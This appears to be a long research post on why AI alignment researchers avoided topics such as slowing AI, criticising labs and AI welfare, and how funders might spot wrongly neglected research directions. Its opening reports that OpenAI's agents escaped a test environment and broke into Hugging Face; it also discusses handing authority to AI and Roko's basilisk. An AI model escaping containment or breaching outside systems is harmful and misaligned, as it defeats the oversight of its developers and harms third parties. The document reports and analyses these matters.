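Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach led OpenAI to pause its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

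Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the workers had signed a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken with many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause.

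Of the first 1,134 people to sign, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have feared for their jobs, even though senior executives had signed, and others may have disliked publicity.

Researchers soon started on the details. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) listed rough proposals after about a week's work. They also answered the objection that a slowdown would give China the lead, arguing that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and may steal American methods.

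In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wanted laws to slow development and limit how quickly AI could improve its own successors. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

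Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But people were now rejecting a particular plan, whereas in 2022 many would not discuss slowing AI at all. The use of the word "pacing" in 2026 still suggests some caution, since Grace had complained that people considered slowing AI only when it went by another name.

### Criticising AI companies

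In "Pragmatism and Pessimization", a post in the series *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers rarely criticised AI companies in public before ChatGPT came out, and he finds only a handful of posts on the subject. He blames fear of powerful people and a habit of excessive charity, which led researchers to treat self-serving arguments as honest mistakes.

Some of Ngo's best evidence is about himself. While writing the post, he reread an old one by Adam Shimi on criticising AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he had been afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI.

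Ngo also remembers hearing Altman argue, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would make AI safer. Altman's reasoning was that if researchers improved their methods early, a later breakthrough would have less unused computing power to exploit all at once. Ngo says he shied away from doubting Altman's sincerity. He changed his mind only after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

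Ngo's fear of alienating OpenAI could have protected safety work, since a company that resents safety researchers may ignore them. But it also suited his career, and he admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Ngo faults Paul Christiano for never publicly criticising the company while working there, but says that he himself and most of his colleagues did no better.

Contracts also kept some people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. These written agreements are stronger evidence than anyone's memory, but they applied only to people who had left one company.

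Among several readers who replied to Ngo, a researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague largely agreed with him but pointed out a difficulty with rewarding integrity. People admire Kokotajlo because he left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. Somebody with better foresight would never have joined, and nobody would have heard of them. Ngo's readers pay attention to him partly because he used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo conceded that they should be more sceptical of his advice because of the money and prestige he got from OpenAI.

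Another commenter thought the problem was deference more than a desire for status. In this commenter's view, nobody is in charge of the field, so junior researchers copy what respected people do without learning why. That would make their silence more like an informational cascade than self-censorship. Neither account fully explains Ngo's memory of flinching, because he avoided the criticism even in his own thoughts.

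The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team disputed the claim of harm but mostly did not address the charge of fear. He said that Ngo had shown how alignment research made AI more profitable but had assumed, without careful analysis, that it did almost no good. He was defending his own line of work, but he also said he would change it if somebody showed that earlier research like it had made things worse. The subject seems to have become safer to discuss, since he politely debated an attack on his employer in public.

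Ngo also had to withdraw an accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size, after other evidence turned up. Wanting to avoid false accusations is a respectable reason for researchers to show companies some of the charity that Ngo regrets.

### Whether AI systems could be conscious

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google put him on leave, called his claims "wholly unfounded" and dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules. Lemoine had published his conversations with an unreleased product, so his dismissal doesn't prove that Google employees could not raise the question of AI sentience.

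Most researchers rejected Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and they had a good reason. A language model learns to imitate human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. But the episode damaged the reputation of research on AI sentience, much as cold fusion damaged that of research on hydrogen in metals.

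Alignment researchers had known about the question of AI welfare for years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considered whether a powerful AI might create conscious minds inside its simulations and make them suffer. Yet no leading AI company seems to have employed anyone to work on AI welfare full time until Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024. Researchers who had only recently persuaded their colleagues to take extinction seriously had little to gain from raising a second idea that sounded like science fiction. This explanation is inferred from their situation, since few of them have described their motives.

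Alignment researchers who avoided the question of AI consciousness could fairly say that nobody had a test for it. Scientists still disagree about what makes a human brain conscious. Some companies trained their chatbots to deny having feelings. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, had rules against claiming preferences or feelings. Such rules protect users from being misled, but they make a chatbot's statements about itself even less useful, because a trained denial is no better as evidence than LaMDA's claims to have feelings.

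In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 other philosophers and scientists suggested a way to assess whether AI systems are conscious. They listed the features that each leading scientific theory of consciousness requires and checked AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building one. The method's reliability depends on the theories behind it, but it gave researchers an alternative to asking chatbots about their feelings.

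Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case the models had interests. The company said it was highly uncertain whether they did.

The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, argued that AI would soon seem conscious without being so, and that people might then become deluded or dependent and campaign for AI rights. He called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous. In November 2025 he told CNBC that only biological beings can be conscious and that people should not be doing such research.

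Suleyman wants to prevent a harm that could happen even if no AI is ever conscious. But research on AI consciousness could help prevent it by giving people good reasons to think that a chatbot feels nothing. In his claim about biology, he assumes an answer to the question he wants others to stop asking. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. Microsoft sells AI as a tool, and Anthropic may benefit if people think its models are sophisticated enough to deserve concern.

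Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave, and treats Claude's moral status as an open question. By then, researchers at one leading company could work openly on AI welfare, while a senior executive at another thought no one should do this work.

### Ideas thought harmful to spread

In a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a user called Roko argued that a future AI trying to do as much good as possible might punish people who had known it could be built but had not helped to build it. The AI would do this because the threat would have given them a reason to help. It would have no reason to punish people who had never heard the argument, since the threat could not have influenced them. If the argument were right, reading the post would put the reader in danger.

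Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the argument on the forum for about five years. He later explained that he had not believed the argument was correct. He was angry that anyone who thought they had found a harmful idea would publish it, and he saw no benefit in spreading such ideas. He may also have wanted to spare the forum embarrassment, but the deletion made him look foolish to many outsiders.

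People who were there still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post backfired. Some say that similar ideas were already circulating on LessWrong and that hardly anyone would remember Roko's version if Yudkowsky had ignored it. Instead, journalists made it famous as "Roko's basilisk". Others reply that deleting posts is ordinary moderation, and that Scott Alexander removed dozens of comments from his blog without causing a scandal. But LessWrong was a shared forum by then, and Roko had written a full post, so people were more likely to notice its removal.

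The ban probably did bring the basilisk to more people. This one case does not show that deleting harmful material usually backfires, because successful deletions go unreported. The same survivorship bias affects stories about rejected scientists.

The ban did clearer harm by preventing members from explaining on the forum why the argument was weak. The argument is weak because punishing people once the AI exists cannot change what they did earlier, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Readers who knew only that Yudkowsky had banned the argument could easily think it was stronger than it is.

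Alignment researchers have also held back technical ideas that might speed up AI progress. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its new research private by default. Janus, an independent researcher who studies language models, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common, according to *What just happened?*. The technique improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. Ngo understands that Janus did not publicise it for fear of accelerating progress.

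The researcher from Prague gives a similar example. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed letting language models write out their reasoning, as a person would on a whiteboard, and building software to let them act as agents. Members published none of this and went back to theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026.

These people gave up credit, which makes a protective motive believable. But nobody else saw their ideas at the time, and anyone can claim to have had a good idea and kept it quiet. One reader of Ngo's post suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code computed from its text. The code reveals nothing about the text, but the author can later use it to prove that the text existed when the code was published. Another reader had considered this but decided that writing up an idea well enough to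 prove its value would take too much effort.

It is also unclear how much withholding an idea achieves. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, so any delay Janus caused lasted only until someone else had the same idea. One commenter thought that having an idea is a small part of the work of improving AI. If so, withholding one slows progress very little.

Companies have more mixed motives for secrecy. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, though an earlier release might have given it a lead. But the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team says he publishes less than he used to because much of the work is dull, some would reveal company secrets, and some makes models more valuable. To publish the valuable work, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about helping competitors. Danger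 to the public is not prominent among his reasons, and he thinks secrecy slows science.

### Handing decisions to AI

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that people in the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they thought this was inevitable, not that it was good. In November he adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view.

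A week after the essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees went further. According to people familiar with discussions inside the company, these employees thought that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to replacing human drivers with self-driving cars once the cars are safer. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters more reliably than people can, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths.

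Ball's word "silent" is partly wrong, because Amodei had discussed such changes in public for years. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day run laboratories and give orders to human scientists. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. Critics had also spoken openly, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people could lose influence as AI took over their roles. Researchers seem to have been more reluctant to say that a handover would be good than to say that it could happen.

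Some AI leaders told Axios privately that they feared talk of turning decisions over to AI would add to a growing public backlash, which gave them a reputational reason to avoid the subject. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, had just objected that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. Rival executives found it easier to speak up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to decide the future.

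Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman, who had opposed the kind of welfare research that Anthropic funds, agreed with Amodei this time.

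The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction because they concern particular jobs. The hardest to fit is a passage in a 2024 essay about a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. This comes close to governing, but he offered it only as one possibility and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

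Axios stood by its report, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Ball told Mills that belief in a handover was extremely common among AI safety researchers, but he works for a competitor and gave no figures. The people who described Anthropic's internal discussions were anonymous. They may have been protecting their jobs, but company confidentiality rules would have given them that reason whatever the topic.

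## How a funder could detect a wrongly neglected direction

Some alignment researchers think their field neglects theory, and others think it was slow to study AI welfare. A funder can't pay for everything that somebody calls neglected. Most rejected proposals deserved rejection, although they are an obvious place to look for wrongly neglected directions.

### How much a rejection reveals

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 unusual directions, of which 100 are good. A panel rejects 95% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. (These numbers are invented.)

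1. The panel rejects 855 bad directions and 40 good ones.
2. A rejected direction therefore has a 40 in 895 chance of being good, or 4.5%. The chance was 10% before the panel met, so its rejection is useful evidence.
3. Now suppose that stigma makes the panel reject 90% of the good directions. It rejects 90 good ones and the same 855 bad ones, so the chance is 90 in 945, or 9.5%.

The second panel's rejection is very weak evidence against an idea, because it lowers the chance that the idea is good only from 10% to 9.5%. Applicants who prove that a panel was prejudiced therefore give the funder a reason to give the rejection little weight, but not a reason to favor the idea, because about nine in ten of the rejected ideas are still bad.

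Stigma also makes the panel's approval a weaker sign that a direction is good. The first panel accepts 60 good directions and 45 bad ones, so 57% of its choices are good. The second accepts 10 good directions and 45 bad ones, so only 18% of its choices are good.

A funder seldom knows which kind of panel it has, because nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have achieved. It could fund a random sample of them, but the sample would need to be large. A sample of 50 would include about two good directions if the first panel had rejected them and about five if the second had, and luck could easily hide that difference. A sample of 400 would include about 18 or 38, but few funders could afford so many.

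A cheaper approach is to look for signs that are more common among good rejected directions than bad ones. If a sign were three times as common among the good ones, finding it would raise the chance that a rejected direction is good from 9.5% to 24%.

### Five signs of wrongful neglect

The histories of neglected questions suggest five signs:

- Critics object to the people instead of the argument. A funder can cross out every sentence in a review that concerns the applicants or their allies, then check whether any objection is left.
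- Nobody can name an attempt that failed. The funder should ask privately as well as searching journals, because researchers often leave failures unpublished, as the Harvard physicists did with their odd Bell test.
- Researchers show more interest in private than their published work would suggest.
- Only people with secure jobs take up the question.
- The question once lacked an instrument or method that now exists, such as Bell's theorem or backpropagation.

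Bad ideas can show some of these signs too. Critics of phrenology attacked George Combe's religious ambitions, but his claims about skulls were also wrong. Young scientists avoid cold fusion, but many laboratories had already looked for the heat it was supposed to produce and failed to find it. Poor career prospects can also occur without disapproval, as they do for biologists who study obscure genes.

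A funder should therefore give the most weight to the lack of earlier attempts and the new instrument, since they concern the question itself. In 1969, no one had run a Bell test, and physicists had a theorem that specified what to measure. Even these signs come from a handful of histories, which are prone to survivorship bias.

### Surveys and maps

An anonymous survey can measure researchers' private interest in a topic. The Fast Grants survey asked scientists what they would do with unrestricted money, but it didn't ask about particular topics. A funder could ask researchers to divide 100 working days among named topics twice, first as they expect to spend them and then as they would if every topic offered the same pay and prospects. If a topic rises from 2 days to 9, researchers are avoiding it for some reason other than lack of interest.

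A gap might only reflect a shortage of data or colleagues, so the survey should include some topics that are difficult but respectable. If the gaps for those topics are just as large, stigma is a poor explanation. People also promise more in surveys than they later do, so the funder could offer a few real grants on the topics with the largest gaps and see who applies.

A funder can count projects or grants to find out where researchers already work. In a post of 2 December 2026, Pranjal Garg collected projects from four AI safety training fellowships and sorted them by theme (*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*). Fellowship projects are a useful early indicator because they influence what newcomers learn. A funder could also use Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, to see which areas already receive money.

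A funder has to ask people to rate the importance of topics, because counts of effort don't measure it. Experts in the field may give a disreputable topic a low rating for the same reasons they avoid it, so it would help to collect separate ratings from people in neighbouring fields and look for topics on which the two groups disagree.

Maps of research also miss work that researchers have relabelled, as many NIH grant holders did in 2025, and work that companies keep secret. A small share of effort may also be right for a direction if the first few researchers have already done most of what anyone can do.

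### Approval by a single reviewer

Four reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10. They give another 10, 10, 4 and 3. The averages are 7 and 6.75, so a funder who ranks proposals by average score will choose the first, even though two reviewers thought the second outstanding.

Discussion can lower the second proposal's average score. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes an experiment in which reviewers tended to lower their scores after learning that a colleague had given a lower one. The experimenters found no evidence that reviewers raised their scores after seeing a higher one. If the two enthusiastic reviewers lowered their scores to 7, the average would fall to 5.25.

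Some funders let each reviewer approve one proposal whatever the others think, a rule often called a golden ticket. The Villum Foundation in Denmark adopted it because panels that decide by consensus may exclude ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance" (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment 2025*). Three members of an international panel independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*).

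The golden-ticket rule changes which projects get funded. Stephan and Franzoni report that about half of Villum's golden-ticket projects, and all of those at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, would have been rejected on their scores. But this doesn't show that the projects were good. By 2023 nobody had run a randomised trial of the rule, and Villum had made other changes at the same time, such as hiding applicants' names.

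In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) points out that a trial may take many years to collect enough projects that only a golden ticket could have saved, because each call produces very few of them. Feliciani also compares choosing a proposal for the ticket before and after the panel meets. Choosing beforehand keeps reviewers free of the panel's influence, but they may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. They can avoid this by choosing after the meeting, but may be discouraged once they hear how much everyone else dislikes the idea.

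Choosing beforehand looks safer for a taboo topic, given how reviewers reacted to lower scores. The funder should also keep secret who used which ticket, since reviewers may fear for their reputations. But secrecy makes it easier to help a friend, so reviewers should have to give the funder a written reason for using the ticket.

Manifund, a non-profit, already does something similar in AI safety. It gives selected people budgets and lets them make grants alone. It had raised $2.25 million for this when it announced its first ten grantmakers for 2025, including Richard Ngo. Manifund says that personal responsibility encourages more speculative grants.

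*Regranting in 2026* describes successes that include two grants from July 2023, one of $2,500 to Neuronpedia and one of $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been working alone for six months. They later collaborated on widely used interpretability tools. The small early grants clearly helped them, but interpretability was already becoming fashionable. The examples show that one person can spot talent quickly, which is easier than spotting a direction that most experts reject. Manifund also chose which successes to describe.

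### Lotteries among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws some or all of the winners at random from the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation tried this from 2017 in a programme for bold ideas in science and engineering. Staff made a shortlist, and a jury that could not see the applicants' names sorted the proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable". The foundation then held a supervised draw from the first two groups. Because it also funded proposals that the jury had picked, it could compare those with the ones drawn at random.

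The two sets had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers, according to a programme director at the foundation. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports the director's talk and was published by DORA, which campaigns for better ways to assess research. After the lottery began, the foundation funded more projects in small subject areas, more women and more early-career researchers. The programme made only 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications over its whole life, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

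The result suggests that the jury could recognise fundable proposals but did little better than chance when choosing among them. The Volkswagen Foundation considers the method particularly suitable for programmes meant to support groundbreaking research.

A lottery helps a neglected direction only if proposals in that direction get into it. A controversial proposal averaging 6.75 would have the same chance as one averaging 7 if the threshold were 6.5, but no chance if the threshold were 7. Stigma can therefore keep a proposal out of the lottery, unless the funder also admits any proposal that one reviewer strongly supports.

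The British Academy awards its small grants by lottery among applications that meet a quality threshold, and it has extended its trial of this method. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended* lists the aims as simplicity, transparency and less work for assessors. By January 2025, grant holders came from 112 institutions, and more than 40 were independent researchers. Independent researchers need approval from fewer gatekeepers, but they also have less protection if their topic attracts ridicule.

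A funder can also hold a lottery before peer review instead of after it. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) describes such a scheme. Compared with an earlier procedure, submissions rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23%. The estimated cost was 68% lower than for ordinary single-stage review. The scheme saves a lot of time, but a taboo proposal that is drawn still goes to the same reviewers. It would help such proposals mainly if applicants were more willing to write a short first proposal than a long one.

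### Funding people instead of projects

A researcher with a long grant and no fixed project can take up a question without asking a panel to approve it. The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that supports biomedical scientists at their own universities. It appoints them for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. The first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two more years of money while looking for other support. A typical NIH grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project.

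*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared Howard Hughes investigators with scientists who held NIH grants. The study covered 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, according to a blog post about it (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Make better science less limits longer time*, 2009). The economists gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators before their appointments.

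In the study's preferred estimates, the programme raised the number of papers its investigators published by 39%, and raised the number that were among the top 1% most cited by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. They used newer keywords and changed topics more often.

The flops make it less likely that the institute simply picked rising stars. A star should have more hits and fewer flops, whereas someone who takes bigger risks should have more of both. But the institute did not appoint people at random, so it may have noticed promise that the economists could not measure. Its prestige may also have attracted citations and good students. *HHMI and NIH*, a post on the blog Nintil, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

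Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso themselves doubt that a funder could easily expand the programme to ordinary scientists. Their paper *NIH Peer Review* (2012) also describes Mario Capecchi's 1980 application for an NIH project grant. Reviewers liked two of his three projects but told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007, but scientists who ignored such advice and failed are harder to find.

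Funding people may also fail to help a stigmatised question, because the committee still chooses the person and may avoid somebody known for a disreputable topic. Howard Hughes investigators had already earned their reputations on work that their colleagues admired. Such funding could therefore give established scientists more freedom without helping a new graduate like John Clauser.

Randomised trials could separate the effects of money, time and freedom. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, suggests choosing NIH grant holders at random and giving them one of these changes:

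- They learn early that an application for renewal must not contain preliminary data.
- Their grant lasts one to five years longer.
- They don't have to write annual progress reports, and the NIH encourages them to follow their results wherever these lead.

In a fourth trial, randomly chosen panels would use quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same proposal takes more credits than the last. One vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. Reviewers can show how strongly they feel about a proposal, but only by giving up influence over others. Azoulay expects all the trials except the one of longer grants to be cheap.

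### Small trials with an agreed end

A funder who can't tell whether a direction is good can pay for a small test before committing much. Suppose the test succeeds for 60% of good directions and 10% of bad ones. A direction that the stigmatising panel rejected starts with a 9.5% chance of being good. Success raises the chance to 39%, while failure lowers it to 4.5%. A second success in an independent test raises it to 79%.

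At $50,000 each, 20 pilots cost $1 million. On average, about two of the 20 directions would be good. About three pilots would succeed, one of them in a good direction. Most of the money would go to bad ideas, but each failure would cost the funder $50,000 rather than the price of a full programme.

The funder saves money only if it stops supporting work that fails. Before the work begins, it should write down which result would end the support and get the applicant to agree. It helps to ask a sceptic too, as the rival consciousness theorists did in their joint experiments. Cold fusion's defenders could always name another untried condition. An agreed rule doesn't prevent that, but it means the funder doesn't have to pay for the next attempt.

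Short trials suit some questions better than others. The Howard Hughes investigators began to outperform their rivals only four or five years after appointment, so a funder who checked at three years would have seen no advantage. CIFAR gave its neural network programme five years. A funder with a two-year rule would also underrate a method that needs a large team or expensive data before it can work.

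When a question will take a long time to answer, the applicant can name an intermediate result that should appear early if the idea is right. Aserinsky, for example, only needed to show in his first year that the sleepers' eyes really moved, not to explain dreaming. If an applicant can't name any intermediate result, the funder would have to take the idea on faith, and there may not yet be a method for answering the question.

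Reviewers could make better use of such trials if they estimated the value of a result separately from the probability of getting it. Stephan and Franzoni propose doing this and multiplying the two estimates. A result worth 3 with a 90% chance scores 2.7, and one worth 10 with a 30% chance scores 3. They recommend estimating secondary findings the same way. A pilot can correct a probability estimate that stigma has lowered, but it won't change the score of a reviewer who thinks the answer is worthless. By 2023 no funder had tried the method.

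### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, has used its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a machine. When it began in 2016, it hoped to make people capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. It later concluded that powerful AI might arrive too soon for that, and started an alignment programme devoted to neglected approaches.

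AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment. The popular ones may be local maxima, which small changes can't improve even though much better approaches exist elsewhere. If so, trying many different ideas would be worthwhile even if most fail. The epistemic landscape models support this reasoning only under some conditions, and nobody knows whether the real landscape meets them.

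The company listed ten ideas, and these four give an impression of the range:

- Find out how the human brain produces empathy and self-control, and build AI systems that work in similar ways.
- Use signals from a person's brain, instead of their stated preferences, to train a model.
- Develop AI architectures whose safety somebody can prove.
- Persuade governments to fund alignment research directly.

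The first idea does fairly well on the signs. Researchers can try it on existing language models without waiting for an instrument. AE Studio guesses that people have neglected it because they confuse learning from the brain with assuming that AI will resemble one, and because alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science. If so, the cause is unfamiliarity, which is easier to cure than stigma. But the company gives no survey or count to support its guess.

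The second idea still needs better brain-computer interfaces, and a company that makes them has reason to recommend it. AE Studio is open about choosing ideas that suit its skills. This makes success more likely, but it also means the list partly reflects what AE Studio is good at. The fourth idea has become less neglected since the British government began funding alignment research.

AE Studio also planned to offer small prizes for suggestions from outsiders. Contestants would not have to do the work they suggested, so a researcher could propose a disreputable topic without spending years on it. But experts would review the entries, and they might share the field's prejudices. The company was also considering searching a large collection of alignment writing for gaps, which would be one of the maps of effort described earlier.

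### Recent calls for alignment research

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. It had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered anything from money for access to AI models to seed funding for new organisations, and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

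This openness helps newcomers, who don't need a reputation in the field. But the foundation drew up the list of research areas with its technical advisers. A direction that all of them dismissed would be missing from the list, and its supporters might not bother to apply.

The foundation looks for projects itself as well as taking applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes how the foundation's staff and trainees do this. They write up a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, interview outside experts, and approach researchers who might do the work. An invitation from a large funder can reassure somebody who censors their own ideas. Staff would detect more wrongly neglected directions if they asked each sceptical expert which failed attempt justifies their opinion.

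The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with partners including CIFAR, other governments, charities and companies. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million.

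The project invited researchers from computer science to cognitive science, which should bring in people who haven't learned what alignment researchers avoid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to. Agent foundations could fit the second. AI welfare and ways of slowing AI development fit neither, so people who work on them need another funder. Such limits are normal for a programme, but a map of its grants would make those topics look unpopular.

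The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It now thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This kind of uncertainty is hardest on people considering an unusual direction, because they will have few other places to apply if the money stops.

Other funders offer different amounts of freedom. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026) offered two sizes of grant, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models whose weights anyone can download, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives a deliberately incomplete list of directions. But credits are useful only to people who run experiments on models, so they don't help a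 theorist who needs a salary.

Any large funder could test these ideas with a small part of the budget for one funding call. Five per cent of a £27 million call would pay for 27 pilots of £50,000. The funder could award nine to proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer, nine at random among the fundable proposals, and nine by average score. It should keep the rejected proposals and every reviewer's original score, because it can't find out what the panel missed by studying only the winners. Nine pilots per method would be too few for a reliable comparison, so several funders would have to use the same design and combine their results.

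### AI as a search aid

AI models can already do some of this work cheaply. A model can read thousands of old papers and list the questions that researchers abandoned because they lacked an instrument. When "everybody knows" that an approach failed, a model can look for the original experiment and report whether anyone tested the approach. A person should check the best leads.

Choosing a new question is harder. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from 24 human experts. By the paper's measure, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

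This could make pilots much cheaper. If the same saving applied to a pilot that needs $50,000 of computing, it would cost about $22,000, and a funder could test more than twice as many directions. But the model did not choose the tasks, and a model that investigates a given question well may be poor at identifying questions that researchers have missed.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A funder who asked such a model for neglected directions might get a list of ideas that were already popular, and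 should not let the same model judge the list.

A model may have learned a field's prejudices along with its facts. A funder could check by giving it pairs of proposals that use the same method, one on a respectable topic and one on a disreputable topic, much as Ceci and his colleagues did with ethics committees. If the scores differ, the funder should require the model to identify a difference in the evidence that justifies the gap. Models are improving quickly, so the funder should repeat these checks with each new one.

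### Weak work, contrarians and dangerous topics

All these methods lead a funder to pay for more bad research. They can also harm careers, since a young researcher who spends three years on a failed direction may find it hard to get another job. A funder who encourages such work should pay for researchers' move to other work, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with its two extra years of support. It should also publish the failures so that later funders can see what has been tried.

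Once money is available for neglected ideas, more people will claim to have one. Many contrarians enjoy being rebels, and some have an audience that rewards them whether or not their research succeeds. Suppose that good directions fall from 10% of proposals to 3% because attention-seekers start applying. Only 2.8% of the directions that the stigmatising panel rejects would then be good, so a funder would need about 35 pilots, instead of about ten, to include one good direction.

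A funder should not give applicants credit for having been rejected. It can ask them for the best objection to their idea and the result that would make them give up. Someone who cares about the question has probably thought about both. A clever contrarian could learn to write good answers, but would find it harder to give up if that result came in. The funder can also discourage contrarians by judging the work privately and not giving prizes for courage.

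Dangerous topics need different treatment. Research that would help people make biological weapons, or make AI more powerful before anyone can control it, may show most of the five signs of wrongful neglect: nobody has published an attempt, experts are privately interested, and the instruments exist. Good reasons for silence are also hard to check, because explaining the danger may spread it.

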